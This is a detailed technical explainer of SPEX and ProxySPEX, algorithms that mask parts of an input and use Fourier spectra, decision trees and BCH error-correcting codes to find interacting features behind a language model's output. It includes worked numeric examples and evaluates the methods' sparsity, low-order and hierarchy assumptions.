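# How SPEX and ProxySPEX find interactions in large language models

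## Masked queries, interactions and what is being recovered

SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) and ProxySPEX are two algorithms for explaining a single output of a large language model. Both take one input, such as a film review or a question with its source documents, hide parts of it in many combinations, and record how the model's output changes. They use these records to find small groups of words, sentences or documents that influence the output by appearing together. SPEX chooses the combinations using an error-correcting code, a tool engineers use to protect data sent over a noisy channel. ProxySPEX chooses them at random and fits decision trees to the results. A group based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published both in 2025.

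These methods treat the model as a black box. They need no access to its weights, and they do not rely on the model's own account of its reasoning, which *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) points out is another model output with the usual weaknesses. They look for what caused an output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which traces a generated statement back to sentences in the prompt, separates "contributive" attribution, which identifies what led the model to write the statement, from "corroborative" attribution, which identifies what supports it. The two can differ, for example when a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. Nothing in the prompt supports the false statement, but the misread sentence caused it, so hiding that sentence should make the statement less likely.

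### Masks and value functions

A feature is any unit of the input that can be hidden, such as a word, a sentence, a document or a patch of an image. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, written as a vector m with one entry per feature, 1 for kept and 0 for hidden. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six features if each word counts as one. The mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) hides "never" and leaves "Her acting … fails to impress", which reads as a complaint.

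The SPEX paper's text uses S for the set of hidden features, but its formula hides feature i when m_i = 0, which makes S the set of kept features. The formula's convention (1 means kept) agrees with the rest of the paper's mathematics and with ProxySPEX. Swapping the conventions doesn't change the size of any Fourier coefficient (defined below), but it flips the sign of those for sets with an odd number of features.

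Each feature is either kept or masked, so n features give 2^n possible masks. Six words give 64 masks, twenty features give about a million, and a 300-word review gives roughly 2 × 10^90, which is far too many to test.

There are several ways to hide a feature. Kang and colleagues replace words with a placeholder token and blur image patches, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences. The choice matters because the explanation describes how the model behaves on these altered inputs, many of which look nothing like its training data.

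The value function f turns the model's response to a mask into one number. For a classifier, this is usually a logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts its scores to probabilities. For generated text, one takes the model's answer to the full input and computes the probability of that same answer given the masked input. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity, which is that sum divided by the number of tokens; since the answer's length is fixed, this changes only the scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prefer log(p / (1 − p)), because the answer's probability p is limited to values between 0 and 1, which makes it an awkward target for regression. For a true-or-false question, Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

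For generated text, f can show that masking made the original answer less likely, but not what the model would have written instead.

Evaluating f on one mask requires one model query. With a large model, these queries take up most of the computation, so the difficulty is to learn something about 2^n values from a few thousand of them.

### One score per feature

The established methods simplify by giving each feature its own score, called a marginal attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several of these methods share one form, which is a constant plus the sum of the scores of the features that the mask keeps. The methods differ in how they calculate the scores.

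*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which queries the model on random masks, counts those close to the original input more heavily, and fits a linear model that gives a non-zero weight to only a limited number of words. The result is a short list of words with their weights.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method, returns Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Adding feature i to a set T of kept features changes the output by f(T with i) − f(T). This change is the marginal contribution of i in the context T, and the Shapley value of i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions over all contexts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) writes the weight of a context of t features as 1 / (n · C(n−1, t)), where C(n−1, t) is the number of contexts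 of that size, so each context size has the same total weight. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, a feature absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

The Banzhaf value averages the same marginal contributions but gives every context the same weight, 1 / 2^(n−1). Most subsets of a large set contain about half its elements, so the Banzhaf value mostly reflects a feature's effect when about half the other features are removed.

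Computing either value exactly takes all 2^n evaluations, so in practice people estimate them. Wang and Jia (2022) faced this problem in *Data Banzhaf*, where they used Banzhaf values to value training data and each evaluation meant training a model. Kang and colleagues estimate Banzhaf values with a linear regression on uniformly random masks, which keep each feature with probability one half. LASSO adds a penalty to this regression that sets most of the weights to zero, and it can need very few queries. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 queries to fit a model over 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so an additive model described the case well.

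An explanation that assigns one number to each word cannot describe every case. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input being explained. For example, "never" and "fails" each make a review sound negative on their own, but together they make it sound positive, an interaction that one number per word cannot represent.

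### Scores for sets of features

An interaction is a set of features whose joint effect on f is not the sum of their separate effects, and its order is the number of features in it. Game theorists have rules for scoring such sets, which go by the name of interaction indices. For a pair i, j in a context T they start from the quantity

f(T with both) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T),

which is zero when the two effects simply add. Larger sets get a longer alternating sum of the same kind. The indices then average over contexts, and the choice of weights again gives different versions, among them the Shapley and the Banzhaf interaction index.

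A related group of indices comes from fitting a polynomial to f. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) scores each feature and every interaction up to a chosen order d. The Faith-Banzhaf index is the best such fit when all masks count equally, while the Faith-Shap index gives more weight to masks that keep very few features or nearly all of them.

Estimating every interaction up to order d is difficult because the number of possible interactions among n features grows like n^d. With 100 features, there are about 79 million interactions up to order 5, and a regression has to estimate a coefficient for each. Thies and colleagues find that such regression estimates are accurate, but only with query budgets that are impractical for higher orders.

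Kang and colleagues put the limit for existing indices at about 20 features, which was also the largest input in the benchmark released with *shapiq* (2024), a software library for computing Shapley interactions. This is a rule of thumb, and the actual limit depends on the order of the interactions. In their own experiments, Kang and colleagues computed second-order Faith-Banzhaf scores on inputs of up to 63 features, third-order scores on up to 31 and fourth-order scores on up to 15. At those limits there are roughly two to five thousand sets to score, whereas an input of 1,000 words has almost half a million pairs alone.

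### The Fourier expansion

SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid the list by writing f in a form where, with luck, only a few terms matter. Any function on masks, however irregular, equals a weighted sum of parity functions:

f(m) = Σ_T (−1)^(number of features in T that m keeps) · F(T)

The sum runs over all 2^n sets T of features, including the empty one. The parity function of T is +1 when the mask keeps an even number of T's features and −1 when it keeps an odd number. Its weight F(T) is a Fourier coefficient, and all the coefficients together make up the spectrum. To get a coefficient from the values of f, one averages f over all masks with the same signs:

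F(T) = (1 / 2^n) · Σ_m (−1)^(number of features in T that m keeps) · f(m)

F(∅), the coefficient of the empty set, is the plain average of f. The coefficients of single features give the additive part of f. If any set of two or more features has a non-zero coefficient, f is not additive.

Converting 2^n values into 2^n coefficients does not by itself reduce the computation. It helps if almost all the coefficients are close to zero and the large ones belong to small sets. The task is then to find a short list of sets, estimate a coefficient for each, and use their sum as a surrogate, a simple function f̂ used in place of the model. Both methods depend on real language models having this structure, which can only be checked empirically.

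Parity is an unnatural way to describe language, since few people would say that a review turns positive when it contains an even number of certain words. The Möbius expansion is easier to read because it writes f as a sum of AND terms, each active only when the mask keeps all of T. Kang and colleagues at Berkeley tried a Möbius algorithm first, but they report that it failed in practice because the AND terms overlap, which magnifies small errors in f. Parity functions are orthogonal, so small errors in f stay small in the coefficients. Simple arithmetic then converts the fitted surrogate to AND terms, so one can search in the parity basis and read the result in the Möbius basis.

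### Faithfulness

Both papers judge a surrogate by how well it predicts f on masks, and call this its faithfulness:

R² = 1 − Σ_m (f̂(m) − f(m))² / Σ_m (f(m) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of f. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The exact score requires all 2^n masks, so in practice researchers estimate it from a fresh random sample. The SPEX experiments use 10,000 masks for each input, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000.

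These test masks are uniformly random, so for a 300-word review nearly all of them keep between 125 and 175 words. R² therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's output when about half the words are missing. A high R² doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate when only two words are deleted from the full review. Testing on these masks also puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because Shapley values have to add up to the output on the full input and weren't designed to predict f when half the words are masked.

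The Fourier expansion and R² fit together neatly. By Parseval's identity, the variance of f over all masks equals the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the empty set:

Var(f) = Σ_{T ≠ ∅} F(T)²

Each set thus accounts for a fixed share of the variance. A surrogate with the correct average, the correct coefficients for some sets, and zero for the rest has an R² equal to the combined share of the sets it includes. An additive explanation therefore cannot explain more of the variance than the share of the single-feature coefficients, however many queries are used to fit it.

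### "Never fails" in numbers

In an invented example, only two features, the words "never" and "fails", can be masked, and the other four words of the sentence stay in place. The sentiment score is 1 with neither word present, −1 with either one alone, and 2 with both.

| Words kept | f | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | −0.25 |
| "never" only | −1 | 0.25 |
| "fails" only | −1 | 0.25 |
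| both | 2 | 0.75 |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average, (1 − 1 − 1 + 2) / 4 = 0.25. For "never", the two masks that keep the word get a minus sign, so the coefficient is (1 + 1 − 1 − 2) / 4 = −0.25. "Fails" has the same coefficient by symmetry. For the pair, the two masks that keep exactly one word get a minus sign, so the coefficient is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.25.

The Banzhaf value of "never" averages the word's effect on the score with and without "fails". Without "fails", adding "never" moves the score from 1 to −1, a change of −2. With "fails", it moves the score from −1 to 2, a change of +3. The average is +0.5, and "fails" also gets +0.5. (With only two features, the Shapley values are the same.) Both words get mildly positive values, although each alone lowers the score. Kang and colleagues show this pattern in a real sentiment classifier, where marginal methods assign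 positive sentiment to "never" and "fails".

The Banzhaf value can be read straight off the spectrum:

Banzhaf value of i = −2 · F({i})

Here that is −2 × (−0.25) = 0.5. The minus sign is there because keeping a feature turns its parity function from +1 to −1. For sets of any size, Kang and colleagues derive

Banzhaf interaction of T = (−2)^|T| · F(T)

where |T| is the number of features in T. For the pair this gives 4 × 1.25 = 5, which matches the direct calculation, 2 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 5. The appendix of the ProxySPEX paper has −2 · F(T) for this index, whatever the size of T. That must be a misprint, as Butler and colleagues cite the SPEX derivation for it. The two formulas agree for single features, but for "never fails" the misprinted one would give −2.5 and turn a strong synergy into a conflict.

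The same function is easier to read in AND terms. Its value starts at 1 and drops by 2 for each word kept, with 5 added back if both are kept.

The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, which are 0.0625 for each word and 1.5625 for the pair, or 1.6875 in total. The two single-word terms account for 0.125 of this, or 7.4%, which is the R² of the best additive surrogate. Three of that surrogate's four predictions in the table have the wrong sign. More queries would not improve the fit, because it already uses all four masks. Adding a term for the pair raises R² to 1.

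### Where the two methods come from

SPEX appeared in February 2025 and was published that July in the proceedings of ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Justin Singh Kang, Landon Butler, Abhineet Agarwal, Yigit Efe Erginbas, Kannan Ramchandran and Bin Yu, all at Berkeley, wrote it with Ramtin Pedarsani of the University of California, Santa Barbara. An earlier paper by some of the same people, on the Möbius algorithm that preceded SPEX, appeared at NeurIPS, another of those conferences, in 2024, according to the bibliography site ML Anthology.

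Butler and colleagues, the same team without Pedarsani, released ProxySPEX in May 2025 and presented it as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2025. In April 2026 the same six researchers published *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, a non-technical overview of both methods. By then, the code for both was part of the open-source SHAP-IQ library.

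## Are the interactions few, small and nested?

Both methods look for a short list of small sets, which assumes sparsity (few large coefficients) and low order (few features in each set). A third assumption, hierarchy, is that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too.

SPEX needs interactions to be few (sparse) and small (low order). Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail without sparsity, and they configure its error-correcting code for interactions of up to five features. Whether the interactions are nested makes no difference to SPEX. ProxySPEX relies on all three properties. It needs nesting because its decision trees reach a large set of features through smaller ones.

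### Counting the coefficients

Kang and colleagues counted the coefficients that SPEX kept on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small model that cannot generate text, classified film reviews by sentiment. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small generative model, answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage. The table gives the average number of coefficients kept.

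| Features in the input | Reviews (words) | DROP (words) | HotpotQA (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | – | 108 |
| 16–31 | 209 | – | 96 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 77 | 79 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 56 | 73 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 59 | – |
| 256–511 | 100 | 57 | – |
| 512–1,023 | 86 | 36 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | – | – |

For long inputs, all of these counts are tiny compared with 2^n, as any list that fits on a computer would be, so it is more useful to look at how much of the variance the kept coefficients explain. For the shortest reviews, SPEX matched the classifier perfectly but needed 37% of all possible sets, which is hardly sparse. The reviews of 16 to 31 words give much stronger evidence of sparsity. For them, 209 coefficients, about 0.02% of the possible sets, gave an R² of 0.97, so everything SPEX left out adds up to about 3% of the variance.

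The counts for longer reviews are harder to interpret. They fall as the reviews get longer, which would be odd if they measured how many interactions a text contains. R² also falls, to 0.71 for the longest reviews. It seems more likely that SPEX found a smaller share of the interactions, since the number of queries grew less than threefold (from about 16,000 to 43,000) while the reviews grew roughly a hundredfold. Eighty-two sets of at most five words can cover at most 410 words, less than half of a 1,024-word review.

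On DROP, R² was only 0.48 to 0.67, so a short list of coefficients is weak evidence that the spectrum is sparse. SPEX sorts the spectrum into 256 groups, in three different ways, and reads off a coefficient only where one dominates its group, so it can only return a sparse answer. The missing variance might be in a few large coefficients that SPEX overlooked, or in many tiny ones. A 256-word passage has 32,640 pairs of words. If those pairs shared half the variance evenly, each would account for about 0.0015% of the total, and SPEX would miss them all.

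Butler and colleagues provide a somewhat more independent count, because the trees in ProxySPEX can use far more coefficients than SPEX returns. 500 trees, each three splits deep, can contain up to 32,000. Yet on film reviews and captioned images, the largest 200 or so coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full fit, so the trees learned a sparse function. The model's own function could still be denser, because trees fitted to a few thousand masks would also miss coefficients that are numerous but tiny.

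### Small inputs, every mask

Two studies from 2026 avoid overlooking coefficients by masking so few words that they can query every mask. Both write f as a sum of AND terms, as in the Möbius expansion, and OR terms, which are active when the mask keeps at least one feature of a set. OR terms suit redundant evidence, such as two documents that each state the answer.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, chose ten content words to mask in each prompt and left the rest of the text in place. They used 20 prompts from financial texts, 20 from Wikipedia, and 16 open models ranging from BERT-large to models with about 14 billion parameters. The value function was the log-odds of a chosen next token. Ten words give 1,024 masks and about twice as many possible terms, of which they report 50 to 150 as salient per prompt. They describe the match between these terms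 and the model's outputs as close, but do not quantify the error.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues studied 50 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Their features were the words of the question and the answer options. One of their examples has 13 words, which gives 8,192 masks and 16,384 possible terms. They report that the largest 3% or 5% of the terms reproduce the outputs with "minimal" error, but again give no figure for the error. In the 13-word example, 3% is roughly 490 terms and 5% is roughly 820.

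The extraction procedure in both studies favours sparse answers. It splits f for every mask into an AND part and an OR part, using the splits that minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Even with this freedom, an arbitrary function on 1,024 masks would generally need about 1,024 terms, so finding only 50 to 150 large ones is real evidence of sparsity, though loosely measured. But if ten words can take a hundred terms, 82 coefficients are unlikely to fully describe the model's output on the long reviews, which run to a thousand words.

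There is also a theoretical argument for sparsity. Lou and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that a network has few salient interactions if three conditions hold: interactions above some order are negligible, the average output rises as the mask keeps more features, and the average output does not drop too steeply as features are removed. The first condition is the low-order assumption itself, so the proof cannot support that assumption. The second can fail for ordinary language, as in the "never fails" example, where keeping only one of the two words gives a lower score than keeping neither.

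### How large the sets are

For short inputs, a regression can include every set of words or sentences up to a given size, and the gain in R² from one size to the next shows roughly how much variance sets of that size explain. Kang and colleagues ran such regressions as baselines. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, single words explain 84% of the variance, adding pairs brings this to 96%, and adding triples brings it to 99%. On HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, the corresponding figures are 38%, 63% and 77%, and adding sets of four brings the total to 84%. Small sets therefore describe the sentiment classifier very well and the generative model less well, since around 15% of the generative model's variance seems to involve interactions among five or more sentences.

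SPEX's own output is less useful as a test. Kang and colleagues say they chose the limit of five because the sets are usually smaller. But the decoder's guarantee covers a set only if its size plus the number of errors in the readings is at most five. With two errors, the guarantee doesn't cover a set of four.

Studies of AND and OR terms do find some large sets, but these seem unreliable. When Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prediction, the two models shared 2 to 22 terms, mostly of low order. Another 58 to 78 terms appeared in only one of the two models. These were of higher order, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and found that the terms covering more than two thirds of the words changed the most.

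Random masks also make large AND terms hard to detect. If each word is kept with probability one half, a mask keeps all nine words of a nine-word AND about once in 512 tries. The term therefore contributes about a hundredth as much variance as a two-word AND with the same weight. If a model needs nine facts together to reach its answer, R² will barely reflect that interaction.

### Measuring the nesting

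Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the Direct Subset Rate, which they compute from the list of feature sets with the k largest coefficients. For each set on the list, they form every subset that leaves out exactly one feature and record the fraction of these subsets that are also on the list. The rate is the average of these fractions, with the empty set's fraction counted as 1.

Their example lists four sets: ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set scores 1. Removing the only feature from {1} or {2} leaves ∅, which is on the list, so both score 1. Removing one feature from {1, 3} leaves either {1}, which is on the list, or {3}, which is not, so it scores 1/2. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) / 4 = 7/8.

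Two further rates give each set all or nothing:

- The Staircase Rate is the share of listed sets that one can build up from ∅, one feature at a time, without leaving the list. In the example it is 100%, since {1, 3} can be reached through {1}.
- The Strong Hierarchy Rate is the share of listed sets whose subsets are all on the list. Here it is 75%, because {3} is missing.

Butler and colleagues computed the rates on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. The Direct Subset Rate stayed above 80% at every list length they tried, and the Staircase Rate was close to 100%. The Strong Hierarchy Rate fell somewhat as the list grew, but they still took it as strong evidence of hierarchy.

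A list can have high rates without any fully nested interactions between features. A purely additive function with a non-zero average scores 100% on all three rates, because its list contains only single features and the empty set. If single features and the empty set make up 60% of a list, and the rest are pairs with only one of their two members on the list, the Direct Subset Rate is 80% and the Staircase Rate is 100%. The Strong Hierarchy Rate is only 60% because none of the pairs is fully nested, which makes it the most informative of the three.

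Butler and colleagues measured nesting in spectra they got by running SPEX on each input until R² passed 0.9. SPEX does not look for nested sets, so the measurement isn't circular, but it covers only spectra that a sparse, low-order method can recover well. In the earlier SPEX experiments, SPEX averaged an R² of 0.76 on reviews of this length at the largest budget. The models tested for nesting were DistilBERT and CLIP, which scores how well an image and a caption match. Neither generates text, so the evidence of nesting in generative models is indirect.

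### Why AND terms look nested

Some nesting follows from the choice of basis. Take a function that is 1 when the mask keeps features 1, 2 and 3 and 0 otherwise, which is a single AND term. Write p_i for the parity function of feature i (−1 if kept, +1 if hidden). Then m_i = (1 − p_i) / 2, and the AND term is

m_1·m_2·m_3 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3) / 8

= (1 − p_1 − p_2 − p_3 + p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 − p_1p_2p_3) / 8

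Each product of p's is the parity function of the corresponding set. All eight subsets of {1, 2, 3} therefore have a coefficient of size 1/8, and all three hierarchy rates equal 100%. For an OR of three features, the coefficient sizes are the same except for the empty set, where the size is 7/8.

Any model that responds to combinations of features should therefore have a nested Fourier spectrum, even if it doesn't build large interactions out of smaller ones. In this example, every single feature and every pair has a coefficient, although none has any effect unless the rest of the triple is present. Counts of coefficients can also mislead, since a single AND of five words produces 32 of them.

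This makes hierarchy more plausible for generative models than the two measured tasks alone would. If a few small AND and OR terms account for most of the output of the models that Lou et al. and Qin et al. studied, those models' Fourier spectra should be largely nested too, unless the terms happen to cancel.

### What would break the assumptions

Cancellation can happen in ordinary language. In the "never fails" example, the AND term for the pair has weight 5, which contributes −1.25 to the Fourier coefficient of each word. Each word's own weight of −2 contributes +1, giving the −0.25 computed earlier. If those weights were −2.5 instead, the single-word coefficients would vanish and only the pair's would remain. In a symmetrical double negative, either word alone reverses the sentiment and the two together restore it. This is a pure parity function, with no hierarchy.

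Longer parities break low order as well. Imagine a puzzle in which each of ten sentences reports that someone turned a coin over, followed by a question about which side is up. Hiding any one sentence reverses the correct answer. For a model that keeps track, f is a parity function of ten features. Apart from the average, its spectrum has a single non-zero coefficient, so it could hardly be sparser. But the set is twice the size that SPEX's decoder is built for, and it has no important subsets to guide ProxySPEX's trees. (Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do badly on sparse functions without nesting.)

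Sparsity fails when the output depends a little on everything. Suppose a model gives its original answer exactly when at least 51 of 101 sentences remain, no matter which. Single sentences then account for about 64% of the variance. Another 11% is spread evenly over 166,650 sets of three, and the rest over larger sets. Both methods would stall at an R² of about 0.64, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether the remaining interactions were too many, too large or not yet found.

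## How SPEX finds interactions with an error-correcting code

SPEX has to pick out perhaps a hundred large Fourier coefficients from 2^n candidates, so it chooses masks that mix the coefficients in a known way. One batch of queries combines all 2^n coefficients into a few hundred sums. SPEX uses further batches, with slightly altered masks, to identify which set of features has the dominant coefficient in each sum. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search.

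The plan comes from signal processing, where the same expansion is called the Walsh–Hadamard transform. Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli (2013), in *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity*, sorted its coefficients into bins and peeled them off one at a time. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *SPRIGHT*, extended the procedure to noisy data. Kang and colleagues derived SPEX from SPRIGHT, but they report that unmodified SPRIGHT failed on every problem they tried. The error-correcting code described below is one of their changes.

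### Sorting coefficients into bins

SPEX starts by drawing a random matrix M with b rows and n columns, where each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each row is a mask, and adding rows entry by entry, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives more masks. SPEX queries the model on all 2^b possible sums, including the empty one. Kang and colleagues set b to 8, which gives 256 masks.

Write k for a set of features as a 0/1 vector, with a 1 for each member. The vector Mk has one entry per row of M, which is 1 if that row keeps an odd number of k's features. If ℓ records which rows went into a mask, the mask is Mᵀℓ, and the parity of k on it is

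⟨Mᵀℓ, k⟩ = ⟨ℓ, Mk⟩

So the parity depends on k only through Mk. Two sets with the same Mk have the same parity on every mask in the batch, and no calculation on these answers can separate them. A small Fourier transform of the 2^b answers therefore returns 2^b numbers, one for each possible value j of Mk:

U(j) = sum of F(k) over all sets k with Mk = j

Engineers call this mixing "aliasing", and each j is a bin. For a 300-word review and b = 8, each bin is the sum of 2^292 coefficients. But if the spectrum is sparse, nearly all of these coefficients are close to zero, so a bin with one large coefficient has roughly the value of that coefficient.

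A toy function with four features shows the arithmetic:

f(m) = 3(−1)^(m₁+m₂) + 2(−1)^(m₃)

It has an interaction {1, 2} with coefficient 3 and a single feature {3} with coefficient 2. Suppose the rows of M are 1001 and 0101. The four masks are then 0000, 1001, 0101 and their sum 1100, and f returns 5, −1, −1 and 5. The small transform averages these answers with four different patterns of signs:

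U(00) = (5 − 1 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 2

U(10) = (5 + 1 − 1 − 5) / 4 = 0

U(01) = (5 − 1 + 1 − 5) / 4 = 0

U(11) = (5 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 3

After four queries, we know the values of both coefficients but not yet which sets they belong to. Bin 11 contains {1, 2}, {4}, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, and a coefficient of 3 on any one of these sets would give the bin the same value, 3.

Choosing the entries of M by coin flips matters for long inputs. In their introductory example, Li and colleagues use rows that each pick out one feature, so a set's bin depends on which of those features it contains. With eight such rows and 1,000 words, about 98% of all triples contain none of the eight chosen words and would land in the same bin. A random row picks out about half the features, so small sets spread roughly evenly over the bins.

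### Shifting the masks

To identify the sets, SPEX repeats the batch with a shift. It picks some features and switches them in every mask, hiding those the mask kept and restoring those it hid. Each set k stays in the same bin. If k contains an odd number of the switched features, its parity reverses on every mask, so F(k) enters the bin with the opposite sign. Otherwise, F(k) keeps its sign.

In the toy case, one can switch a single feature at a time. Bins 10 and 01 stay at zero throughout.

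| Feature switched | Answers | Bin 00 | Bin 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5, −1, −1, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −1, 5, 5, −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | −1, 5, 5, −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 1, −5, −5, 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5, −1, −1, 5 | 2 | 3 |

Switching feature 1 turns the 3 into −3 and leaves the 2 unchanged, so feature 1 belongs to the interaction in bin 11 and not to the one in bin 00. Switching feature 2 has the same effect. Switching feature 3 flips the sign only in bin 00, and switching feature 4 flips neither sign. So bin 11 holds {1, 2} with coefficient 3 and bin 00 holds {3} with coefficient 2, which fully recovers f.

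With four features, this method takes more queries than testing every mask would, since five batches of four make 20 queries and only 16 masks exist. Those 20 queries cover only 12 distinct masks, because the shifts by features 1, 2 and 4 all land on the same four. The *shapiq* library's example for the algorithm of Kang and colleagues uses 384 queries on eight features, which have 256 masks. The settings in the SPEX experiments also call for more queries than there are masks on any input of up to 14 features, which helps to explain the perfect score on the shortest reviews.

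### Fewer shifts with a BCH code

Switching one feature at a time takes n shifts, which is too many for a long input. With 1,000 words, three matrices and 256 masks per batch, this would take about 770,000 queries. Switching many features at once reduces the number of shifts needed.

Each shift gives one bit per bin, which records whether the sign flipped. If every interaction had only one feature, about log₂ n shifts would be enough to identify it. Each feature would get a binary number, and the i-th shift would switch every feature whose number has a 1 in the i-th place. The flips in a bin would then give the feature's number, so ten shifts would cover 1,000 features. This scheme fails for pairs because a pair can produce the same pattern as a single feature. Features 1 and 2, numbered 01 and 10, together produce 11, which is also the pattern for feature 3 alone.

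More generally, p shifts give each feature a p-bit tag that records which shifts switch it. An interaction's pattern of flips is the sum of its members' tags, again with 1 + 1 = 0. Identifying interactions requires that no two small sets of tags have the same sum.

Coding theorists solved this problem around 1960 with BCH codes, which engineers use to correct errors in digital transmissions. A BCH code that corrects t errors gives each feature a tag of roughly t·log₂ n bits. This is close to the minimum, since there are about n^t / t! sets of t features and each needs its own pattern. SPEX arranges the tags as the columns of a matrix P, whose rows are the shifts, so the pattern for a set k is Pk.

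Kang and colleagues set t to 5. Their query counts imply 27 coded shifts for inputs of 12 to 36 features, 40 for 93 to 215, 50 for 467 to 973, and 55 for up to 1,992. Below about 27 features, the code uses more shifts than switching the features one at a time would, so its only advantage there is that it tolerates errors.

That tolerance comes from a neat trick. A full codeword consists of k followed by Pk, which makes n + p bits. The queries give SPEX only the last p bits, and some of those may be wrong. SPEX fills the first n places with zeros, as if the set were empty, and hands the whole word to a standard BCH decoder. The word then has one wrong bit for each feature in k and one for each misread sign. The decoder can repair up to t wrong bits, so it recovers k whenever

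(number of misread signs) + (order of the interaction) ≤ t

Kang and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The features of the interaction count as errors, and correcting those errors reveals the interaction. With t = 5, the guarantee allows up to three misread signs for a pair and none for a set of five. Three misread signs out of 50 is an error rate of 6%, so the guarantee holds only when few signs are misread.

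The decoder finds the wrong bits with the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which solves for their positions algebraically and never searches through the possible sets.

The shapiq documentation for SPEX describes the degree parameter as a soft limit. According to the documentation, the algorithm may return interactions of any order, and going beyond 5 usually helps little. But the limit should be hard for the decoder in the SPEX paper. That decoder corrects at most t bits and uses one correction for each feature in the set it returns, so the set cannot have more than t features.

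### Hard and soft decoding

At best, a bin in a real spectrum contains one large coefficient and many small ones. Suppose the toy function had another term, (−1)^(m₄). The set {4} shares bin 11 with {1, 2}, so the five readings of that bin change from 3, −3, −3, 3, 3 to 4, −2, −2, 4, 2. Their sizes now differ, which shows that the bin holds more than one coefficient, but their signs haven't changed and still identify {1, 2}.

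Hard decoding uses only the signs. SPEX divides each shifted reading by the unshifted one and records a 1 if the ratio is negative and a 0 otherwise. Every bit therefore depends on the unshifted reading. If the small coefficients in that reading together outweigh the large one and have the opposite sign, every bit flips and decoding fails.

Hard decoding also ignores the size of each ratio. If the new term had a coefficient of 2.9, the readings would be 5.9, −0.1, −0.1, 5.9 and 0.1. The ratio for feature 3 is 1 and looks reliable, but the other three ratios are so close to zero that slight noise could flip them. Soft decoding treats the size of each ratio as a measure of confidence. Kang and colleagues use a simple version called Chase decoding, which ranks the possible bit patterns by how well they fit the ratios, runs the hard decoder on them in that order, and stops at the first one that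 decodes. This can correctly decode a bin with more than t errors if most of the wrong bits have ratios near zero.

The size of the ratio would be the right measure of confidence if the noise were Gaussian and equally strong in every reading. Kang and colleagues don't know what the noise in their bins looks like, and they call their rule a heuristic. They also say that some faster soft decoders perform comparably. The shapiq version uses soft decoding by default.

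### Subtracting and decoding again

When the decoder returns a set, SPEX first checks that the set belongs in the bin it came from (Mk = j). When b is 8, a wrong set passes this check about once in 256 times. SPEX then correlates the bin's readings with the sign pattern the set should produce, and accepts the set only if the correlation exceeds 0.9.

SPEX needs these checks because BCH decoders sometimes find a set in pure noise. For t = 5, about one random pattern in 120 lies close enough to some codeword for hard decoding to succeed. Soft decoding tries several patterns per bin, so it has more chances to return a false set.

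For an accepted set, SPEX estimates the coefficient by correcting the sign of each shifted reading and averaging the results. In the toy example with the extra term of 1, the shifted readings −2, −2, 4 and 2 become 2, 2, 4 and 2, and their average is 2.5. The true coefficient is 3, and the error comes from {4}. With more shifts, the contributions of the other sets tend to cancel out.

SPEX runs the procedure with three independent random matrices (C = 3), all using the same coded shifts. A coefficient that shares its bin with another large one under one matrix may be alone under another. Once SPEX has found a coefficient under one matrix, it calculates that coefficient's contribution to its bin under each matrix and subtracts it. This may leave another coefficient alone in a bin, so SPEX decodes the changed bins again and continues until no bin yields an acceptable set.

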